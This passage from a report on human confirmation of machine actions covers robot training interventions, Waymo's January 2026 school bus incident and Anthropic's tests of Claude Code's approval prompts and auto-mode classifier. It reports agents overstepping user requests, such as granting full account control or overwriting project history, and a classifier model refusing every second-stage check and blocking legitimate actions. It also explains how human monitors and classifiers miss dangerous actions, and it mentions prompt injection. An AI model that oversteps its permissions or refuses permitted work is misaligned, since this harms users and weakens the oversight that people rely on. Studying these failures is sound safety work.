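The model and the Blocker worked best together. But the results in the water world also show that a Blocker can do well in tests and still miss dangerous moves during training. On held-out examples, a Blocker with 1,000 steps of human data caught 96 percent of the dangerous moves if the data came from an ordinary agent, and 100 percent if it came from the agent with a model. During training, the agents still entered the water 157 and 22 times, respectively. They had probably reached situations that were rare in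 the test examples, as the Road Runner agent did.

A four-by-four grid is also much simpler than a kitchen, so the small amount of human data is a poor guide to how much a robot would need.

### Why people step in on real robots

In recent work on real robots, people intervene during training mainly to get the robot unstuck. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a computer memory module. With a standard method, in which an operator takes over whenever they see fit, people controlled the arm for 34.3 percent of training steps, and the trained arm succeeded in 81 percent of attempts. Deng and colleagues then added software that estimates how close the arm is to finishing and, if progress stalls, steers it towards a promising situation from earlier attempts. With this software, people controlled the arm for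 14.6 percent of steps, and the success rate rose to 88 percent.

Deng and colleagues conclude that slow, unproductive exploration takes up more of people's time than catastrophic failure does, but they still want a person present for rare and unsafe failures. A successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also keeps a human override as a separate safety layer.

*Q-OIL* found the same motive in people's behaviour. Participants supervising simulated robots in 24 training runs tended to step in when the robot had not made progress over the preceding steps. The quality of its current action hardly differed between the moments when they stepped in and when they didn't. The researchers then built a training method that treats human corrections as hints about what to try. On a real robot arm, it needed almost 30 percent less human effort than the methods they compared it with.

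In the Atari experiments, the human intervened when the proposed action was catastrophic, but people often intervene on these robots because the robot has achieved nothing in the last few seconds. A Blocker trained on those interventions would learn to recognise when a robot is stuck, and might let through a fast movement towards someone's elbow.

Some researchers even tell operators to limit their interventions. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a procedure in which the operator guides the robot completely for the first three to five attempts. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets it explore until time runs out. The operator demonstrates the whole task again only after five failures in a row. Fixed safety boundaries limit what the robot can do in the meantime, so the procedure doesn't rely on the operator to prevent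 harm.

Taking over can itself be risky. In Pong, moving up was always safe, but *ROVE* cites research in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made a robot with a complex body abruptly change posture.

### Teaching a robot to predict its own failures

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent system most similar to the Blocker and tests it on a real robot arm. The system is meant to prevent failures that a person would have to fix, such as breaking a fragile object or knocking a ball out of reach. Before the robot starts to practise, a person spends 30 to 60 minutes per task steering it through examples of doing the task, failing at it, and recovering from a near-failure. The software learns to predict failures a few steps ahead, and when the predicted risk is too high, a separate recovery policy acts instead.

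Deliberately showing the robot failures is a version of the 2017 proposal to look for catastrophes. It lowers ρ, because the person no longer has to wait for the robot to fail by chance. Over 50 practice attempts at each of three tasks, the system reduced these failures by 73.1 percent on average compared with the same training without it. As in Bahety and colleagues' system, someone has to think of each kind of failure first.

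Failures are also harder to predict when they are difficult to see. When Deng and colleagues tried this approach on their own tasks, people controlled 24.6 percent of the steps, less than with the standard method, but the success rate fell from 81 to 77 percent. They attribute the drop to tasks such as inserting the memory module, where a near miss looks almost the same as a success.

People can no longer realistically check every action at the scale of current training. The robot in Li and colleagues' experiments acted about five times a second. At 0.8 seconds per check, a person would need four seconds to check each second of movement. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues trained 16 two-armed robots at once on eight tasks, such as restocking shelves and making tea, and collected about 60 hours of robot experience in a four-hour session. Operators stepped in when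 they judged it necessary, and the shared policy reached an average score of 95 percent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with up to 96 robots and no additional expert supervision of their actions.

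## A driverless car that asked about a school bus, January 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, runs robotaxis in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. No person checks each action, but when a situation is ambiguous, the car sends a question to someone in a remote office. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, one of these cars stopped for a school bus, sent a sensible question, received the wrong answer and drove past the bus.

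The main source is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

### What happened on East Oltorf Street

At about 7.55 a.m., a bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. The weather was clear and it was already light. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus that is showing its stop signals. This one had its red lights flashing and both of its stop arms out. (A stop arm is a sign that folds out from the driver's side.) The NTSB gives this order of events:

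1. The Waymo car, which was empty and heading east, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car, still stopped, asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane.
5. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

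Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and there was no crash. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask its question. That may be true, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) places the Waymo behind the bus, but the NTSB says it was coming from the opposite direction.

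The investigation is still open. The NTSB has added a similar incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. As of early December 2026, the agency had not published a final report or named a probable cause for the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, wrote that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

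### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a person somewhere else gives a driverless vehicle information or advice but doesn't drive it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares this to the help a dispatcher gives a truck driver. If nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, it is supposed to do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

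Aurora was replying to Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use remote staff. The replies describe different jobs. May Mobility's agents can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, which is consent in the ordinary sense. Tesla's agents can drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, as a last resort. Waymo's agents answer questions and suggest routes.

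Waymo described the procedure in its letter to Markey. The car starts every request, and agents don't watch cars between requests. Software sends the request to an agent trained for that type of question, such as whether the cabin is clean or how to get around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission time. The agent then returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

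Meanwhile, the car keeps trying to resolve the question itself. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car does so before the agent replies. Chernova and Veloso's robot could also continue without waiting for its teacher.

What agents see depends on the company. Zoox's letter describes a tool that shows them what the car's software detects by sight and sound, along with the car's planned actions. The NTSB has not said what was on the screen in Novi or how long the agent looked at it.

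Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the size of its operation as of 17 February 2026:

| | |
|---|---|
| Agents on duty at any time | About 70 |
| Cars in the fleet | 3,000 |
| Distance driven per week | Over 4 million miles |
| Rides per week | Over 400,000 |
| Median one-way delay, US centres | About 150 milliseconds |
| Median one-way delay, centres abroad | About 250 milliseconds |

About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo for using agents abroad, whose connections have longer delays and who need only a local driver's licence. It asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US licence could explain the wrong answer in Austin.

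Neither seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, where the typical delay is about a seventh of a second, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so even a picture a few seconds old could have shown them. This connection may have been much slower than the median, but the NTSB hasn't reported any such problem. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. A car that waits at a standstill for a yes or no should tolerate far more delay than one that somebody is steering remotely.

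### Why nobody outside the company can compute an error rate

One wrong answer is much more alarming if agents have answered this question a hundred times than if they have answered it a million times. Markey asked the companies how often their vehicles call on remote staff, and according to his office all seven refused to say. Waymo called its figures confidential, saying they would help competitors. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most requests themselves.

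That is a fair objection to measuring the cars' autonomy by the number of requests. But to show how reliable its agents are, Waymo would need to publish how many answers they gave and how many were wrong.

The staffing figures give only an upper limit on how many questions the agents answer. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a combined 11,760 hours a week. If each answer took ten seconds and the agents never paused, they could give about 4.2 million answers a week, or roughly one for every mile the fleet drives. The true number must be lower, but it could be half that or a thousandth of it.

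The number of school buses doesn't help much either. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the company's cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week. Many of those buses were probably moving, and Waymo hasn't said how often its cars ask about the ones that stop.

The number of wrong answers is also unknown. This one came to light because the car broke the law in front of a camera-equipped bus. If an agent wrongly says the signals are on, the car waits a little longer, and nobody outside the company is likely to notice. If an agent wrongly says they are off, but the car's software has already resolved the question, the error may also go unnoticed. Markey also asked for a list of crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part, and Waymo withheld that too.

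Waymo could probably work out an error rate itself. It logs every interaction, checks a sample, and measures its agents by "correctness and handling time". But a single correctness score could mislead it just as an approval rate could. If only one in 50 questions about buses involved a bus with active signals, an agent who always answered "No" would be right 98 percent of the time and have a catch rate of zero.

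An outside audit doesn't show how often agents catch a car's mistakes either. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification company, spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance centres and confirmed that its practices followed the industry's guidelines. Those guidelines cover matters such as training and the difference between advising a car and driving it, but an agent can complete all the required training and still give a wrong answer.

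### The car was right to stop

Until the agent answered, the car behaved as a cautious designer would want. It stopped before any other vehicle did, asked the agent because it was unsure, and stayed where it was, which was both legal and safe. If no answer had come and the car had kept waiting, it would not have broken the law.

Confirmation is meant to restrain a robot, but here the human's answer allowed a car that was already behaving safely to proceed. This changes the value of asking, because the earlier formula compares asking with acting immediately, whereas a stopped car that doesn't ask will keep waiting.

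Let q be the chance that the signals really are active, and e the chance that the agent says "No" when they are. Let g be the benefit of driving on sooner when the signals are off, and L the loss from passing the bus when they are on. Suppose that the agent always releases the car when the signals are off, and ignore the cost of the agent's time. Compared with waiting, asking is then worth

W = (1 − q)·g − q·e·L

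and it breaks even when the agent's error rate is

e* = (1 − q)·g / (q·L)

Suppose that passing an active school bus is 500 times as bad as a needless wait.

| Chance that the signals are active | Highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 56 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 1 in 4,500 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold for others. The more strongly a car's sensors suggest that the bus is active, the more reliable the agent has to be for asking to be better than waiting. A car that is fairly sure the bus is active should wait for it to leave instead of asking.

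The car can't wait forever, though. If a bus breaks down with its lights flashing, someone has to decide how traffic gets past. This car might also have driven on without an answer, since Waymo's cars keep trying to resolve their own questions. The NTSB hasn't said what the software would have done.

### The agent was asked for a fact

The car asked the agent what was in view, not whether to drive past the bus, and its software turned the answer into a movement. An agent who handles one short question after another may not think of "No" as permission to pass a line of waiting children. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" apparently had a similar problem. A question that stated the consequence might have made the agent look more carefully, and designers have proposed such requests.

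This question also combined two others. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If the car had asked the agent separately whether there was a school bus and whether its stop arm was out, a mistake about one might have been easier to spot. For example, software could have checked "Yes, it's a school bus" and "No, the arm is in" separately against the camera images.

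Asking for facts still has advantages. An agent who only has to recognise a flashing light can answer quickly, without judging the speed of the traffic or the width of a lane. The car also remains responsible for steering and braking. But an agent asked only for a fact may not realise how much depends on the answer.

One agent's answer was enough to release the car. If each agent wrongly said "No" one time in a hundred, two agents whose mistakes were independent would both be wrong only one time in 10,000. But like the two Patriot batteries, the agents wouldn't be fully independent if they relied on the same source, the car's cameras.

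### Whether the car could have rejected the answer

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice, and his office writes that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. In its letter, Waymo says that the car can reject an agent's suggestion and is designed to refuse unsafe routes. It gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

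In the cyclist case, the car could check the suggested route with its own sensors and detect the cyclist, but in Austin it was asking because its sensors couldn't settle the question. Once an agent had told it that there were no active signals, the road ahead may have looked clear, and a check for possible collisions would have found nothing wrong. This is an inference from how Waymo describes the system, since the NTSB hasn't explained why the car accepted the answer.

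If the inference is right, the car's ability to reject advice mainly protects against hitting something. The car would probably have braked for a child who ran into the road. But the law requires drivers to stop before any child appears, because a child crossing in front of a bus can be hard to see until it is too late.

A fixed rule that no answer can release the car while a stop arm is out would work only if the car could recognise the stop arm, which was what it had asked about. A more practical rule might make the car wait for a set time or request a second opinion whenever an agent's answer contradicts what the car's sensors suggest.

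### Nobody has established why the agent said "No"

School Bus Fleet's headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates what the NTSB has reported. The NTSB has said that the agent's answer was wrong and that the car then drove on, but not why the agent gave that answer.

The agent may have replied without looking, looked carefully at a poor image, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. Four cars had already driven past the bus, and an agent who saw them might have taken them as evidence that the signals were off. All of these would be failed confirmations, but only replying without looking is clearly rubber-stamping.

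The working conditions give some reason to suspect haste, though they don't show what happened in those few seconds. Waymo measures how long agents take, and pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator missed more conflicts under time pressure. But Waymo also takes agents off live work immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, which gives them a strong incentive to answer correctly. Agents can log out whenever they are tired, and Waymo's systems reassign their work.

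Waymo's records could probably narrow down why the agent answered wrongly. If the agent answered in half a second, or had answered "No" to the previous 40 questions, rubber-stamping would look much more likely. If other agents gave the same wrong answer to the same images, the images or the question would be the better explanation.

### An earlier software error

Waymo's cars had also passed school buses in the autumn of 2025, but for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars are supposed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

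The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then carried on. Waymo's engineers identified the error in October, and by 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the error and no collisions. In December it filed a formal recall, which required only the software update the cars had already received.

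In the error that Waymo describes, the software released the car without an agent's input. In January, two months after the update, the car stopped and then drove on after an agent answered. Requiring an agent's approval before a car passed any stopped school bus might have prevented the autumn incidents, but only if the agents recognised active signals better than the one in Novi did that morning.

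### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo argues that its cars are safer than human drivers, both in general and around school buses. In its letter to Markey, the company says that over 127 million miles its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin school district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations during the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Waymo has also worked with the district on tests to learn more about its buses' lights and stop arms.

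Most violations involve human drivers partly because most cars have one, so the comparison with humans is less reassuring than it sounds. It would be fairer to compare how often each kind of driver passes the stopped buses it meets. Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo told Axios, in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that the November update had made its cars better than humans in these situations. There isn't enough public data to check either claim.

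Critics also object that Waymo kept driving while the problem continued. The Austin district had documented 19 incidents by late November 2025. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly and then went on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were getting on and off buses. Topka (2025) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, asked the company whether it would comply in a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, but Waymo refused the district's request.

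Koopman wrote before the NTSB published its preliminary report, so these criticisms are not about the agent's answer. They are still relevant to it, because if Waymo had paused its service at those times, or put safety drivers in the cars as Koopman suggests it could have, nobody in Michigan would have needed to answer the question alone.

### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA had been investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses since October 2025, after one in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished updating its software. The agency will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

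The query does not establish that the update failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on whether a violation is seen or recorded. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

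NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and it hasn't said how many of the later ones involved a remote agent. If the software again drove on without an agent's input, Waymo needs a better update. If more agents gave wrong answers, the company also needs to change the questions it asks them, their training or the number of people who must agree before a stopped car moves.

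## An experiment on 1,053 testers approving a coding agent's commands

Nobody outside Waymo can work out how often its remote staff miss an active school bus. More is known about people who supervise software agents, because researchers can slip harmful requests in among ordinary ones without endangering anyone. Anthropic, an AI company, paid for a large test of this kind using Claude Code, its agent that writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. The user consents to these actions in the same sense as a person confirming a robot's actions, so the share of harmful commands that users refuse directly measures their catch rate.

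### What the testers approved

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving the request did no damage.

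Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6 percent with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier that can decide in the user's place, and it blocked 937, or 89 percent.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

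| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, 943 would have been blocked, raising the catch rate only from the classifier's 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a person working alone at the testers' catch rate would stop one dangerous command for about every 7,400 requests. A person checking what the classifier had allowed would stop one for about every 175,000 requests.

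The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if they had spotted these as often as the rest. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too, which makes a person a weaker backup than the 13.6 percent suggests.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether one tester in seven was careful throughout or everyone was careful about a seventh of the time. The difference matters to employers because picking better approvers would help only in the first case.

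### Approval fatigue

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fall in scrutiny as a person answers more requests is called approval fatigue.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers got past 50 requests, and people who approve everything quickly may reach that point more often than people who stop to read.

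Fatigue also explains only a small part of the result. Testers who had barely started already missed five in six dangerous commands, so ending every session before anyone got tired would have raised the overall catch rate only from 13.6 to about 17 percent.

### What users do with the requests

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this alone proves little about how carefully they look. It is more revealing that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents to them before it starts a piece of work. They are clearly willing to say no to a proposal they have read and have an opinion about. (A plan can be clumsy without being dangerous, so the 39 percent is not a catch rate.)

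Many users turn the requests off. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A catch rate measured on the requests people answer leaves out the ones they have switched off, so it overstates how much the rule protects them.

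Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approved by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using a fast tool.

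### Whether 13.6 percent is a fair figure

The testers had little reason to worry, because they were not working on their own code and a command that deletes everything in a temporary test environment does no lasting harm. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2 percent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers who approved the command may have read it and sensibly decided that it didn't matter. Developers protecting their own work would probably do better.

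The task should also have been easier than in real life, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the planted command was clearly dangerous. A real agent's mistakes often look like reasonable steps towards what the user wanted.

Two independent studies found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. In one version, 34 people approved or denied each of the 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers received 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Twenty of the volunteers saw an ordinary approval prompt with a short description of the action.

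| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 | 34 | 20 |
| Harmful requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% |
| Harmless requests approved | Not reported | 94.1% | 91.7% |

The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one difference. Yan's requests were in plain language, for example, and the whole task took about 11 minutes. The results also depend on how harm is defined. Only four of Yan's 34 participants stopped the assistant from phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 27 stopped it from announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Many participants probably thought the phone call was helpful.

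The 13.6 percent catch rate is for one dangerous command hidden in a long series of safe ones, with nothing of the approver's own at risk, so it isn't a general rate at which people catch dangerous requests. The long series of safe requests is realistic, and there are good reasons to think it lowers the catch rate.

### Why people miss rare dangers

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

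Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a variant of the experiment in which ten of the twenty participants could press a key to take back their previous answer. Everyone looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Participants without the key missed 10 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 31 percent when one image in 50 did. Half of the participants did the rare-target part first, and the order made no systematic difference, so tiredness is unlikely to be the main cause of the higher miss rate.

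When people could press a key to take back an answer, they missed only 10 percent of the rare tools. They had often pressed "absent" out of habit before they noticed the tool. Some people who approve a dangerous command may likewise realise their mistake a moment later, but taking back the approval would help only if the machine had not yet acted.

The effect also appears in experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1 percent of all the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same images in a laboratory session where half of the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. The laboratory differed from the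 clinic in other ways too, but one would expect radiologists to try harder in the clinic, where they believe the patients are real.

People can miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

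Rarity alone probably can't explain why the testers missed 86 percent of the dangerous commands. The radiologists were looking for cancer, and Fleck and Mitroff's participants for tools, but nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look for dangerous commands. They were trying to finish a coding task, and the approval requests interrupted it.

Repetition is another likely cause, since a coding agent's permission requests look almost the same every time. People pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times, an effect psychologists call habituation. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, who found that people accept a consent dialog without much thought when it resembles ones they already know.

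Anthropic's experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of dangerous commands being rare. A tester who reaches the fifty-first request has seen the same box 50 times and has also learned to expect safe commands. Researchers could plant dangerous commands more often in some long sessions than in others. The catch rate should hold up in the sessions with more dangerous commands if rarity is the cause, but fall in both kinds of session if repetition is.

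Some approvers look carefully and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, reports that they ran tests and inspected results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects in some than in others. Missing problems this way matters less when a command is clearly dangerous, but it would matter a great deal when the danger is subtle.

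### How the classifier replaces the user

Anthropic calls the alternative to manual approval "auto mode". It has been the default on Claude Code's individual and team plans since August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that a later release made it the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it handles each action:

1. If the action can't change anything, such as reading or searching a file, it goes ahead. So does anything the user has allowed with a sufficiently narrow rule.
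2. If the action edits a file inside the project folder, it also goes ahead, because the user can review the edit later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model with written rules about what to block. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
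5. If it blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running with no user present, it stops.

Like the Blocker in the Atari experiments, the classifier does a job that a person would otherwise do, but it follows written instructions rather than learning from a person's refusals as the Blocker did. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The classifier blocked the attempt because the role went far beyond the request.

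The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It left out the results because they might contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in a file or web page to take control of an agent. But the classifier therefore lacks some facts it needs. If a user writes "cancel my job" and Claude picks a job number from a list, the classifier can't check whose job it is.

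The second look reduces needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the share that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

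This is why Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August announcement still recommends that users review such changes themselves, which is sound advice only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

### The comparison of harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how much harm each one did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of flagged auto mode sessions.

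This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users choose their mode, and people who work on risky systems may prefer manual approval. The sessions came only from accounts that let Anthropic use their data, and the model that did the grading can make mistakes.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If 10,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode, the reported percentages would mean about six seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and seven in auto mode. Auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. These counts are invented, and the real ones could just as well favour auto mode. Without the real counts, the comparison doesn't show which mode is safer overall.

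Anthropic also sells the product, and auto mode makes it more useful by letting Claude work longer without interruption. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside tests, especially of the classifier.

### Independent tests of the classifier

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 tasks that made the user's goal clear but deliberately left vague which files, jobs or services the agent was allowed to touch. Auto mode stopped only 19 percent of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions it did check, the classifier caught only about 30 percent of those that went too far and blocked 32 percent of the legitimate ones.

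Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested newer versions of three products on the same 128 tasks. Claude Code's classifier caught 11 of 24 out-of-bounds actions. The equivalents in OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code caught 6 of 84 and 7 of 35, respectively.

In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a limit that was not stated in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that colleagues' files were off limits. Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had each product judge the same actions again.

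| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, original request | 33% | 8% | 20% |
| Catch rate, limits stated | 92% | 74–80% | 80% |
| Harmless actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Harmless actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

(Claude Code's first figure is lower than 11 in 24 because the classifier gave different answers when the researchers repeated the test.)

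A stronger model helped much less than a clear limit. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, Claude Code missed only one of the 24 actions instead of ten. But the model refused to answer all 197 times at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134, so the catch rate alone made the stronger model look much better than it was.

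These results don't contradict the 89 percent in Anthropic's experiment, because the commands there were clearly dangerous whatever the user had asked for. But they limit what that experiment shows. A user may know which files belong to a colleague, and human confirmation is supposed to add that kind of knowledge. Neither team asked people to judge the same actions, so nobody knows whether users would have done better than the classifier here.

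Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests of deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted attacks in records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. Its miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12 to 7 percent. In the other test, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without any permission checks, so the test provides very little evidence of what the classifier adds.

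In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but notes that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that any classifier could stop an attack in which the agent follows a package's instructions and runs an ordinary-looking download tool that secretly steals data. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. The equivalent for a robot would be to limit its speed or lock up the knives, which works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

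### What carries over to robots

People who approve a robot's actions are probably also more likely to miss dangers that are rare. A robot that asks before every use of the microwave will nearly always be holding a safe bowl, so its owner is much like a radiologist who sees one cancer in a hundred scans. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when hazards were rare, and describes the effect as hard to reduce. The approver's job therefore gets harder as the robot improves, as with the Pong agent.

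The method could also be used with people who approve robot actions, but it would need more care. Waymo could occasionally send its remote staff a recorded image of a bus with its stop arm out, as the radiology researchers did with mammograms, and count how many people answer "No". The answer to a planted request must never reach a moving car. The method works best for approvers who depend on the robot's cameras, since someone at a kitchen counter who can see the real bowl would notice a fake photograph.

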